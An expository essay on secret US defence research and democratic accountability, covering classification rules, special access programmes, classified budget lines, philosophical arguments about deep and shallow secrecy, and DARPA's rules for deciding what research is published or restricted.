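# Secret military research and democratic accountability for advanced technology

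## What secret defence research is and what accountability would require

Secret defence research is research and development that a government pays for and withholds from the public on grounds of national security. Sometimes it withholds only the results, and sometimes the purpose or existence of the work. In the United States the practice dates largely from the Second World War. Quist recounts in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that before 1940 the country barely restricted the exchange of scientific information, apart from a small amount that the armed services held back. That year a few American scientists began keeping their results on nuclear fission out of journals, for fear of helping Nazi Germany. The success of the wartime projects then led the government to fund far more defence research, and it classified much of that work. In a democracy, people who hold public power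 are supposed to answer for how they use it, which is hard to arrange when the public cannot see what they are doing.

The same defence budget pays for both open and secret research. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of AI language models, is open work that anyone can read and check. Its acknowledgements list the support, with the award number, that co-author Xiang Ren of the University of Southern California received from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military.

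The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) is the published budget request for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), the part of the US defence budget that pays for new technology. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The Air Force's pages list hundreds of named items and end with line 999, "Classified Programs", which totals $29.1 billion for fiscal year 2027 with no programme named. That is nearly six times DARPA's whole request. The Navy's pages give exact sums for eight code names, including CHALK CORAL ($996 million) and LINK PLUMERIA ($499 million), without indicating what any of them is.

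Across all the services, the department asked for $58.7 billion for classified programmes out of an RDT&E total of $343.7 billion, or about 17 per cent. That share is only a rough guide. It excludes some obscure spending, because the eight code-named Navy lines add up to $4.6 billion and the classified total can include at most $2.8 billion of Navy money. It may also be too high. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*, the Air Force department's full 2027 budget includes $52.3 billion that goes straight to other agencies, a practice that has long funded secret intelligence programmes. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that money, if any, is in line 999.

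### How research becomes secret

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with security clearance because its release could harm national security. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current American rules. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", a personal power to classify information for the first time. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must fall into one of eight categories, among them weapons systems and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

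The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, the official should leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official should choose the lower one. These rules are sensible, but they depend heavily on one person's forecast, and under the order, the rule on doubt gives nobody a right to judicial review.

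Few people can make the original decision to classify information. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that inspects the classification system, counted 1,661 such people at 19 agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Of these, 694 could classify up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and 4 only at Confidential. But most people with a security clearance can classify "derivatively", which means carrying an existing decision over into a new document. In a research programme, they usually consult a classification guide, which lists the secret facts about the project and the level of each. An engineer writing up a test looks up the result in the guide and marks the page accordingly.

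The guides therefore matter a good deal, but ISOO's inspectors found deficiencies in eight of the nine they reviewed, which came from the Department of Commerce, the Department of State and DARPA. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left the decision to whoever was using the guide. Inspectors also found errors in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents they examined at five agencies. The samples are small, and the most common fault was a missing list of sources, so the findings are evidence of careless administration but hardly of concealment. They do suggest that agencies pay less attention to the reasons for secrecy than the order requires.

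The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Every secret needs an end date, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons data also come under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act. Reform is under discussion, and the Public Interest Declassification Board spent part of 2025 evaluating structural changes, but ISOO was still issuing notices on how to run the existing system in autumn 2026.

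Research can become secret without changing its subject. In the 1970s the aircraft maker Northrop worked on shaping aeroplanes so that their edges would scatter radar waves away from the receiver. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) reports that the engineers drew on a theory from Soviet technical journals, that their work was unclassified, and that the Air Force made it available to Northrop's competitor Lockheed. From 1977 the government treated this work as one of its most closely guarded secrets. A 1972 Pentagon regulation had advised against classifying research except for "an unusually significant scientific 'breakthrough'" unknown to other nations, and officials judged that stealth had become one.

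Stealth went into a special access programme. Access to classified information ordinarily requires a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A special access programme adds requirements beyond those of its classification level and keeps the number of people with access small. Unless the president authorises someone else, only six officials and their principal deputies may create one: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access criteria will not protect it. They must also review each programme every year. For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may limit access within ISOO, the classification system's inspectorate, to its director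 alone.

Controlled unclassified information sits below the classified levels, but the government may not freely release it. It includes personal data, security details, law enforcement files and businesses' proprietary information. The protection must be called for by a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, but no official has to predict damage to national security. Agency staff apply the protection under standards that ISOO oversees. By the end of fiscal year 2024, only half of the agencies that ISOO tracked had finished writing their policies, though the Department of Defense had. The category matters for research because a project that does not meet the test for Confidential can still be kept from the public.

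Companies also keep trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because competitors lack it. Managers decide what to protect. Quist counts such proprietary information among the few limits on scientific exchange before 1940, when the state still took little interest. The company enforces this private right through contracts with its staff and through the courts, and it need not show that disclosure would harm anyone but itself. A trade secret is meant to give the company an edge over competitors, whereas the White House order forbids officials to classify anything in order to restrain competition. The order also does not cover work that a company does for itself and that the government neither owns nor controls. A defence contractor may well hold both kinds of secret in the same building, and an outsider who is refused information may not know which kind is the reason.

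### What accountability would require

Democratic accountability means that those who hold public power must explain their decisions to citizens or their representatives, who can judge and sanction them. An arrangement can fail on any of the five parts of this definition.

Accountability requires an identifiable person or office to answer for the research, which is one reason the White House order makes classifiers put their name or a personal identifier on what they classify. They may answer to voters, a legislature, a committee or a court, so long as that body is independent of the people it judges. What they have to explain also matters, because an official who reports a programme's cost may still say nothing about its purpose, legality or whether it works. An explanation can change the decision if it comes before the money is spent, but thirty years later it can only correct the history.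 Those who hear the explanation also need some power over those who give it, such as the power to refuse funds, remove an official, strike down an act or vote a government out.

Accountability depends partly on when voters get information. Quist cites the 1960 presidential election, in which the challenger campaigned on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. American overflights had gathered evidence to the contrary, but it was secret, so the incumbent party's candidate could not use it, and the challenger won very narrowly. Quist says only that classification possibly affected the result, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Still, voters had the power to sanction the government on election day but lacked the information to use it well.

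The stealth bomber of the early 1980s, later named the B-2, shows how the five parts work together. The secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, was clearly the person who had to answer for the programme. By Collier's account, however, only eight members of Congress knew of the stealth programmes, and Weinberger insisted on keeping the bomber's costs secret. Congress controlled the money, which was the strongest sanction available, but nearly all of its members were in no position to use it on this programme. The arrangement therefore did reasonably well on the first part but poorly on the second and third, which weakened the fifth. In 1986 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee wrote to ask for the basic figures, and Weinberger released some of them.

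Transparency means that information is available, while accountability means that someone can act on it. The language-model paper is transparent because readers can check its method and see which agencies helped to fund it, but reading it doesn't give anyone the power to make DARPA explain why it supported the research or what it plans to do with the findings. Accountability can also exist without public transparency. Under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* provision, the secretary of defense must report on these programmes to the congressional defence committees by 1 March each year. The committees can recommend cutting a programme's funds even if the public sees none of what the secretary tells them.

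Disputes about secret research mix two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The factual question is whether a large programme can stay secret, from whom and for how long. The normative question is whether a government may keep it secret without outside oversight. The stealth programmes were closely held from 1977. In 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown revealed that stealth existed, and the public first saw the bomber in November 1988. Political theorists would say that Brown turned a deep secret, one that outsiders do not know enough to ask about, into a shallow one, where they know that something is being withheld. These dates bear on the factual question but do very little to settle the normative one, because a minister, journalist or leaker may choose to reveal a programme only after the important decisions have been made, and a diligent committee may have watched throughout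 over a programme that was never revealed.

On the normative question there are four main positions, which disagree chiefly about who should hear the explanation and when.

Openness by default is the view that the government should publish its research unless it can point to a specific harm, and that citizens should judge for themselves. Quist accepts that some classification is necessary, but provides much of the case for openness by explaining that voters need information to take part in government and scientists need open criticism to catch one another's mistakes.

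Under secrecy with delegated oversight, the government may keep secrets from the public if a small cleared body, such as a legislative committee, scrutinises them on the public's behalf. Collier defends this position by arguing that the reporting rules that came out of the stealth bomber programme show that secrecy and oversight can coexist.

Under a policy of secrecy now and disclosure later, the public must wait, but a fixed disclosure date is meant to hold officials accountable eventually. Section 3.3 of the White House order provides that historically valuable records are automatically declassified after 25 years, with exceptions. The date is less firm in practice, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has urged the president to scrap the current automatic system because it cannot keep up.

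Executive discretion leaves the decision to the president and senior officials, on the ground that only they know enough to weigh the danger. Quist sets out the reasoning that outsiders would agree with insiders if they had the same information. Outsiders have no way to test that claim, but American courts have usually deferred to the agencies that make it.

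## The argument that secret programmes need public consent

Many democratic theorists doubt that a government may run a research programme which its citizens have had no chance to accept or reject. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who hold public power must justify its use to those subject to it.
2. Citizens can accept or reject a justification only if they have information about what officials are doing and why.
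3. A secret programme withholds that information.
4. A secret programme is therefore illegitimate, unless something else replaces the information.

"Illegitimate" here means that officials have no right to act in the citizens' name, whether or not the programme is foolish or harmful. A secret weapon could win a just war and still be illegitimate. The philosopher Christopher Kutz draws the harshest conclusion, that secrecy undermines the government's right to rule, because people who do not know what the state is doing can neither agree nor object to it. Mokrosinska (2018) sets out and rejects this view in *Why states have no right to privacy*. Other writers put more weight on the "unless" and disagree about what could satisfy it.

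### Why officials owe citizens a justification

Democratic theorists often compare citizens to clients and officials to their agents. An agent acts on a client's behalf, and so has to explain those actions to the client. Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham gave two older reasons for officials to explain themselves publicly.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) Kant proposed a test for the justice of public acts, now known as the publicity principle. An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the person could not make public its maxim, the general rule behind it. A rule fails this test if announcing it would defeat the plan or inevitably make everyone oppose it. Kant took several of his examples from diplomacy. If a state announced that it would break its promise to help an ally whenever its own survival was at stake, nobody would ally with it, so the rule fails. A rule of attacking any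 neighbour that grows too strong also fails, because announcing it would bring on the attack the state feared.

Kant's publicity test does not rule out secret weapons. It applies to the maxim and not to the action itself, which may leave room for actual secrecy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity. A government can announce that it will develop some weapons in secret so that enemies cannot copy them, and lose nothing by saying so. The United States does this in the published order that lets officials classify weapons systems. But the result depends heavily on how the maxim is worded. Officials who secretly expose people to radiation could pass the test by calling it "research for national defence", but would fail if they had to describe it exactly. Failing the test can condemn a secret programme, but Kant warned that passing it does not make a maxim just,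 since a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans.

Bentham's reasons were practical. In his *Essay on Political Tactics* he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and concluded that it should not be the normal system of a regular government. He reasoned that people in power face constant temptation and that nothing restrains them as steadily as public scrutiny. Because he valued publicity for its effects, he was willing to suspend it where it would do harm, such as by helping an enemy. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, an article about his designs for a residence for unmarried pregnant women, shows that he also valued concealment to protect individuals. Bentham would presumably have made officials prove they needed a secret weapons programme, and some could have done so.

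The legal scholar David Pozen argues in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) that even a policy against a single foreign leader involves the American people, because officials carry it out in their name and with their taxes. His argument is one answer to the objection that citizens are hardly subject to a weapon aimed mostly at foreigners. He concedes that foreigners may suffer more from such a policy and yet have a weaker claim to be told about it.

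Another objection is that governments, like individuals, have a right to privacy. The legal scholars Alan Westin and Andrew Murray have defended this view, and Westin extended it to defence programmes. Mokrosinska replies with the case of a stockbroker who ruins a client and then claims that the handling of the money was a private matter. Something is private when other people have no legitimate interest in it, and clients have a legitimate interest in their own money. Her reply seems right to the extent that officials really are the public's agents. It still leaves open a right to secrecy, which can rest on consent. If a woman asks a friend to plan her birthday party without telling her the details, the friend may keep them secret because the woman agreed to it, but the woman can still complain about the party afterwards.

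### What citizens need to know

The case for giving citizens information is strongest at elections. Sagar (2007) observes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that voters cannot judge a government's performance if neither they nor its rivals know what it has done.

Some writers think that democrats ask for too much information. According to the Independent Institute's review of Kogelmann's book *Secret Government*, he finds it surprisingly hard to defend the idea that more transparency is always better, whether the argument rests on the danger of tyranny, on democracy or on legitimacy. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, also cites several studies in which open proceedings made deadlock more likely and lowered the quality of debate. These are reasons not to publish everything, but they are much weaker objections to the argument about consent, which requires only enough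 information to judge by. Officials who want to speak frankly need to keep what they say secret, but not the fact that they are meeting. As Pozen notes, everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and this doesn't seem to stop them from deliberating.

Mokrosinska's own objection is more fundamental. She denies that citizens need to know what a policy contains in order to authorise it. She starts from the widely held view that political authority is "content-independent". On this view, someone who thinks a new tax is unwise must still pay it, because the legislature passed it by the proper procedure. Citizens therefore authorise the power to make decisions under certain rules, not each decision. But if a policy's content is irrelevant to whether citizens have authorised it, she argues, so is their knowledge of that content, and they can authorise a policy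 whose content the state hides from them.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that nobody can have authority over people with whom they cannot communicate, which might seem to rule out secret policies. Mokrosinska answers that many policies do not require ordinary citizens to do anything. In a weapons programme, for example, the orders are for engineers and officers, who know what those orders are, and everyone else only has to keep out.

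This is a serious reply to Kutz, but it does not fully establish that secret programmes are legitimate. On the theories of content-independent authority that Mokrosinska relies on, a law does not bind if it violates people's basic equality or if the legislature passed it by an improper procedure. Outsiders cannot check whether a hidden programme stays within these limits, and Mokrosinska accepts that someone must. Secret programmes are also less like ordinary laws than they seem. A person who lost the vote on the tax could follow the debate, and can now campaign for repeal. Her duty to pay does not show that she has authorised a weapon nobody told her about. Even if citizens can authorise a programme without knowing its content, somebody must know it to hold officials to account.

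### How much a secret programme withholds

Secret programmes differ greatly in how much they hide. The distinction between deep and shallow secrets comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied it to disputes between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work but not what the boss said, the secret is shallow. It is deep if she does not know that the meeting took place.

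Inside a government, some people always know more than others, so Pozen turned Scheppele's two categories into a scale. A secret is deeper if few people know that it exists, if those people are all of one sort, and if outsiders know little about it and find out late. It matters what sort of people know because different officials have different duties. Suppose the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is plotting to kill a foreign prime minister and tells a few lawyers at the Justice Department. Only a few more people now know, but the lawyers will probably object, because assassinating foreign leaders is illegal and their job is to enforce the law.

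The Navy's code-named budget lines fall somewhere in the middle of the scale. Anyone can read that CHALK CORAL exists and how much the Navy wants for it, so a citizen can ask a member of Congress what it is. But Pozen calls a secret shallow only if ordinary citizens also have some ability to estimate its content, and here they have very little. A programme inside the Air Force's single line for classified work is a deeper secret, because outsiders know that the line contains something but cannot know about that particular programme.

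The depth of a secret also depends on how one describes it. During the Second World War any American could assume that the government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that one of them was nuclear. The atomic bomb was therefore a shallow secret if described as a weapons programme but a deep one if described as a nuclear programme. Pozen admits that he has no general rule for choosing the description, but he suggests looking at whether what people already knew gave them real notice of what was going on. By that standard the bomb was a deep secret. The radiation experiments that the government carried out on human subjects during the war were even more clearly deep secrets, because few people would have imagined that it was doing such a thing.

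The depth of a secret matters morally, whatever its subject. People who know that officials are withholding something can demand to see it, or vote against those who refuse. If the secret is deep, they don't know it exists and can do neither, so they depend entirely on the good faith of the people who keep it. The keepers never have to give their reasons to anyone likely to disagree, and outsiders who know something useful have no cause to come forward. Pozen adds that a deep secret forces citizens to support a policy they could not have anticipated. They may then attribute its effects to chance or to the wrong causes.

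Pozen argues persuasively that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones, but not every deep secret is wrong. A surprise party is a deep secret, for example, and a shallow secret may conceal something dreadful.

### Thompson's dilemma and three ways out

The political theorist Dennis Thompson looked for a substitute for the missing information. His article *Democratic Secrecy*, first published in 1999, starts from a conflict that Mokrosinska and Pozen also discuss. Citizens must be able to hold officials to account, which requires knowing what officials are doing and why. But some policies that citizens might well approve cannot work if officials disclose them. Asking for consent to such a policy ruins it, but an official who doesn't ask never learns whether people would have agreed. Thompson compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

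Voters may want an effective defence as much as they want control over it, so there are democratic reasons for secrecy as well as for openness. There are three main proposals for how voters could have enough of both. Each looks different when applied to a government secretly developing a new kind of bomb in wartime.

The government could disclose the programme afterwards, once the information is no longer sensitive. Voters could then look for wrongdoing and blame those responsible, and officials who expect this may behave better from the start. Disclosure afterwards may be good enough for many weapons. If voters think a secret aircraft was a waste of money, they can elect people who will scrap it.

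Disclosing a programme later gives the public no say over effects that can't be undone. Americans learned of the atomic bomb in August 1945, after their government had dropped it on Hiroshima. No vote could then bring back the dead or erase the knowledge, now shared by the whole world, that such a bomb works. Pozen would treat the CIA's plot against the prime minister as a deep secret even if the agency told the public immediately after the killing, because outsiders could no longer influence the decision. American rules open historically valuable records after 25 years, so many of the officials will have left office before voters find out what they did.

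Early disclosure can be just as hard to reverse, since a government cannot take back a bomb design once an enemy has read it. Officials therefore risk an irreparable mistake whether they tell the public about such a weapon too early or too late. That is a strong reason for someone outside the programme to examine it before anyone uses the weapon, even if the public cannot.

Under partial disclosure, the government publishes some facts about a programme and withholds others, as when the secretary of defense released basic figures for the stealth bomber in 1986. This works well if the facts that citizens need are not the ones that would help an enemy. An enemy can learn little about how to build a bomber from its price, for example. Partial disclosure works badly when the existence of the programme is itself sensitive. In 1943 even a rough budget for uranium research might have exposed the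 programme. Pozen describes how intelligence services piece together a "mosaic" from scraps that look harmless one by one, although he points out that citizens can do the same and that deep secrecy deprives them of the pieces. Partial disclosure therefore suits a better version of a familiar weapon much better than it suits an entirely new one, about which citizens have the most to decide.

The third proposal, most closely associated with Thompson, is that citizens should debate the rules of secrecy. He calls this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Officials admit that they keep secrets in a certain area, give their reasons in general terms, and publish the procedure they use to decide what to keep secret. For example, the American classification order publicly states that the government may classify weapons systems, who may do it and for how long, but it reveals nothing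 about the weapons themselves.

Public debate about a general policy of secrecy doesn't tell citizens much about the bomb either. Mokrosinska notes that Thompson himself conceded that people who judge a policy in general terms often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. A debate in 1942 on whether the government could keep weapons research secret would probably have ended in overwhelming agreement. It would not have led anyone to ask whether the United States should be able to destroy a city with a single bomb.

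### Consent to the rules of secrecy

Defenders of secret defence research can reply that the public need only consent to the rules. Voters know that the government develops weapons in secret, and they go on electing governments that do so. A sensible person who wants the country to be safe must also want the means, including keeping some things from the enemy. The US Constitution requires the government to publish its accounts only "from time to time", and a federal appeals court, in a case that Pozen cites, read the debates over those words as leaving room for secret military spending. Pozen thinks it fair to call secrecy a victory for democracy, and more than a concession to necessity, if the public has authorised officials to keep certain kinds of secret and they do so faithfully and face review afterwards.

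This is a good argument, but some of the consent it relies on is rather weak. American voters have not voted on the classification order, which is a presidential directive, not a statute. They choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once, so it is hard to take their choice as agreement to secret research. Silence shows consent only if people had a real opportunity to object, and someone who thinks there is too much secret research may find no candidate who agrees.

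Deep secrets raise a bigger problem. An official may sincerely believe that the public would approve of a programme if it knew about it, but she could test that belief only by telling more people, which would make the secret less deep. Pozen also doubts that it is rational to agree in advance to actions one will know nothing about. He compares such agreement to voting to give up the right to vote.

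Mokrosinska reaches the same limit with a different argument, although she is far more favourable to secrecy. When officials mark a document "classified", they tell citizens to keep away from it, and citizens can obey that instruction or challenge it. Officials who keep a deep secret cannot give the instruction without revealing that the secret exists. Citizens also cannot demand an account of a programme they have never thought of. She therefore holds that democratic states may be entitled to shallow secrets but not to deep ones. Consent to the rules covers the Navy's code-named programmes better than it covered the atomic bomb, at least if the programmes themselves are not very surprising.

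Pozen's remedy is largely to make deep secrets shallower. According to National Security Archive's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010), he recommends that officials disclose secret activities in general terms and that other agencies and branches of government oversee them where possible. The archive, which campaigns for the release of government records, still found his conclusions "very troubling" because they leave so much room between full exposure and complete concealment.

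### Secrecy without consent in emergencies

Others think that officials do not need the public's consent when the country is in danger. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have made the best-known modern case for executive discretion, notably in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and can act quickly and in secret. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld applies similar reasoning to the atomic bomb. As Mokrosinska reports, he regards self-preservation as the most fundamental business of a democracy. The wartime government hid the bomb from the public, and many people who worked on it did not know what they were making. Schoenfeld holds that this secrecy was legitimate because the project seemed necessary for American democracy to survive.

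The argument for deep secrecy is strong. A government that loses a war can no longer answer to its voters. Even a vague announcement can do damage, because an enemy then knows there is something to look for. Pozen, who dislikes deep secrecy, grants that it can give officials more time and preserve surprise. He imagines health officials who find a few cases of an unknown virus and keep quiet until they know whether it is dangerous. If it turns out to be harmless, they will have prevented a panic.

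But he also uses the example to show what is wrong with leaving the choice to health officials. They know more than anyone else about the virus, but they have no special expertise in weighing the danger of a panic against people's interest in protecting themselves, and by telling nobody they make that decision alone. Similarly, physicists and generals can say how powerful a new bomb will be, but that does not qualify them to decide for everyone else whether a democracy should have it.

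Mokrosinska makes the more radical objection that necessity never makes secrecy legitimate. Those who appeal to necessity usually weigh the benefits of secrecy against the public's right to hold officials to account. Many philosophers would allow this if the danger is great enough, because they think a right holds only up to some threshold of harm. She thinks the threshold will not stay fixed, because somebody has to decide where it lies and each new threat is a reason to lower it. Worse, once a rule allows officials to override a right in certain conditions, they will start to treat the right as conditional.

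Her evidence for the slippery slope is suggestive. The British government used a veto intended for exceptional cases to withhold the minutes of Cabinet meetings from March 2003 at which ministers had discussed military action in Iraq. The Information Commissioner, who regulates access to official information in Britain, warned that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional, so the public might wait 30 years to read any of them. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in 2015, the French authorities used emergency powers to put climate activists under house arrest. These cases show that officials stretch such powers, but not that the powers only ever grow, and Posner and Vermeule are sceptical of that idea.

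Mokrosinska distinguishes legitimacy from vindication, so her argument does not require a state to let itself be destroyed. Someone may be right to break into a car to get an injured person to hospital, even though there is no general permission to break into cars. Similarly, a government may be vindicated in keeping a deep secret during a crisis, so long as it regards this as a single act and not as a policy. Her book *State Secrecy and Democracy* bases legitimate secrecy on the authority of a democratic state, not on a suspension of that authority.

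Necessity is a much better defence of the Manhattan Project than of secret research in general. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller saw government secrecy as a "grim necessity" for extreme circumstances, and gave the example of a legislature that votes money for research into a new weapon. *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, an essay that returns to his debate with H. L. A. Hart, treats this idea as quaint and hopelessly outdated. The defence budget supports that judgement, because the Department of Defense requests money for classified programmes every year, under standing rules, rather than once in a crisis. Officials who want to defend these programmes as legitimate will therefore have to rely mainly on the public's consent to those rules.

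## How DARPA decides what is published and what is classified

If secret research is to rest on the public's consent to rules, the content of those rules matters. DARPA has rules for what it must leave open and what it may keep secret, and many of them are public. The US government created the agency in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. Its programme managers choose problems and pay universities and companies to work on them. If an idea works, military or commercial partners develop it into usable technology.

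According to DARPA, its awards for fundamental research carry no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements. How much research this covers depends on what counts as fundamental and who decides.

### The fundamental research rule

The rule goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Ronald Reagan issued on 21 September 1985. In the early 1980s officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities, and they pressed some scientists to withdraw conference papers. A National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson concluded in 1982 that open science accounted for very little of the leakage. The directive gave universities the clear line they wanted between work that the government could restrict and work that it could not.

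The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. Aftergood reported in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (2008) that the directive made classification the only means of limiting the disclosure of research for national security reasons. This matters for accountability because an identifiable official has to answer for a decision to classify, whereas nobody has to answer for an informal request to withhold a paper.

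Informal restrictions spread anyway after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Jacques Gansler, a former under secretary of defense, and Alice Gast, a former vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had chaired a National Research Council committee on science and security. In a 2008 article that Aftergood quotes, they wrote that many research institutions had reported more limits on publishing and on who could take part in government projects. They also worried about the growing number of projects labeled "sensitive but unclassified", the kind of middle category that the directive had ruled out.

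On 26 June 2008 John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, sent the armed services and defence agencies a memorandum reaffirming the directive. He told them not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless the research was classified or a statute, regulation or executive order required it. He also told them not to manage such research in a way that led to restrictions on foreign researchers.

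The exception for statutes, regulations and orders is large. For example, it leaves export-control law in place. In 2010 a presidential order also created the category of controlled unclassified information, which gave officials a firmer legal basis for withholding some unclassified work. A project that counts as fundamental largely escapes these controls, so the way DARPA applies that label greatly affects which work is restricted.

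### From proposal to publication

Suppose a university team has an idea for proving mathematically that attackers cannot take over a drone's software. In the summer of 2026, the team could have responded to DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a year-long call for research on artificial intelligence, computer security and complex systems such as power grids. It would submit an abstract and then, if DARPA invited one, a full proposal.

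The team says in its proposal whether it believes the research is fundamental, but the government has "sole discretion" to decide. DARPA states on its website that each solicitation specifies whether the research is fundamental, but in the 2026 call it left the question open until it had seen the proposals. A general method for proving things about software would probably qualify. Work on a particular military drone might not, because the results could reveal how well the aircraft performs. DARPA gives that as one reason for imposing restrictions, and its other example is manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defence.

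The directive's definition is little help in close cases because it refers to what scientists ordinarily publish, and a new field may have no settled custom. The team can negotiate the terms or turn down the money, but it cannot overrule DARPA. However, the decision comes before the work begins, so a student who needs publications can find out in time to choose another project.

The fullest public account of how DARPA decides what can be published is an instruction to its staff on releasing information (DARPA, 2015). It was due to expire in 2025 unless DARPA renewed or extended it, so the details may have changed. Under the instruction, researchers can publish fundamental research without submitting it to DARPA's release process. The published research may well look like the language-model paper that DARPA helped to fund.

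Research that starts in the open may later be classified, because programme managers must periodically review all research awards for possible classification. The deputy director can also approve an "exemption" that makes a project's results subject to review, provided that DARPA writes it into the contract or grant, so researchers see the restriction before they sign. DARPA reconciles this exemption with the 1985 directive through its definition of fundamental research. Applied research stops being fundamental if it is highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems or critical manufacturing technology, and if the contract records the agreed restrictions.

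If DARPA decides that the drone project is not fundamental, the team has to ask before it publishes. The 2015 instruction sets out the steps:

1. The programme manager submits the full and final text, normally at least 15 working days before the team needs an answer.
2. The programme manager reviews the technical content and certifies that the text is suitable on security grounds.
3. Security specialists look for classified information and for technical data under export or distribution controls.
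4. The strategic communications office checks that the text is consistent with government policy.
5. DARPA approves the text, approves it with amendments, or refuses.

Clearance of an abstract does not cover the paper that follows it, and a subcontractor has to send its request through the main contractor.

Reviewers can refuse a paper on much wider grounds than those for classification. They should withhold details that would help an adversary develop countermeasures, design details that could harm America's economic advantage, and descriptions of programmes that the military will soon deploy. The instruction also requires great care with sensitive topics, including space, infectious diseases and "military applications", a term that could describe nearly anything DARPA funds. If the drone team had found a weakness in an aircraft that the Air Force already flew, the Air Force would have had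 to review the paper too.

That last requirement is reasonable, since an enemy would want to know about the weakness. But the Air Force might also prefer that Congress and the public did not hear of it. The White House order bans classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but that ban does not cover a reviewer's refusal to release an unclassified paper. The instruction is not evidence that reviewers abuse this freedom, and it does not indicate how often they refuse papers.

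Department of Defense employees handle every stage of a dispute over a refusal. A programme manager who disagrees with a refusal can take the dispute through the agency to the deputy director. If the information came from another agency, the Pentagon's Office of Security Review decides.

### The classified route

The drone team might instead think its idea is secret from the start. Under the 2026 call, it would have no authority to produce classified material for the call, including a written proposal, until it got a form from DARPA setting out the security requirements. It would also need cleared staff, approved computers and an approved building.

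DARPA publishes only an outline of some programmes. On 2 March 2026 it published *Bordeaux* (2026), a solicitation for a special access programme at the Top Secret level. The "program background" section is a single sentence stating that Bordeaux "will research cyber security performance in AI". An outsider cannot tell whether this means protecting AI systems from attack or using them to attack other computers. The solicitation also states that the research phases last 36 months and that DARPA expects to fund several teams. The rest is in a classified addendum.

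Bordeaux is a fairly shallow secret on Pozen's scale, because its name, its broad subject and the office responsible for it are public. But the public document contains almost no information for judging whether the work is wise.

The conditions for reading the addendum also limit who can criticise the programme from inside. Each organisation needed a suitable secure facility and could nominate up to 12 people, all US citizens with a final Top Secret clearance. Requests were due 25 days after DARPA posted the solicitation, although the agency had published an earlier notice. DARPA encouraged small businesses and historically Black colleges to apply, but an organisation without a secure facility could hardly have built one in that time. The bidders were probably firms and laboratories that already did secret work.

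Knowledge passes easily from open work into secret work, because researchers on Bordeaux can read every open paper that DARPA has funded. Researchers who do open work cannot read what Bordeaux produces, so knowledge passes the other way only when officials choose to declassify a result or clear an unclassified part of it for release.

### New limits on partners in 2026

In 2026 the Department of Defense added several security measures for fundamental research. They limit whom researchers may work with, not what they may publish.

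Under a January 2026 memorandum from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, the Department of War will no longer give fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The ban also covers entities with "a documented history of patent or intellectual property theft", according to the American Institute of Physics in *DOD increases restrictions on fundamental research with foreign entities*. Each year, officials must spot-check every fundamental research award that already has security measures attached and at least a quarter of the others. The memorandum also set up a shared store of risk reviews so that one part of the department can see what another has found.

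In March the Department of War updated its "decision matrix", a guide for officials who have selected a research proposal but not yet funded it. The department says the matrix helps them decide what measures to take against the risks in a proposal (Department of War, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, traces it to a June 2023 policy on reviewing fundamental research for risk.

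Under the June 2026 call, DARPA does its own version of this review for the senior and key people on any fundamental research project it selects for a grant or similar agreement. It checks them for "undue foreign influence" separately from the scientific review, and finishes the check before making the award.

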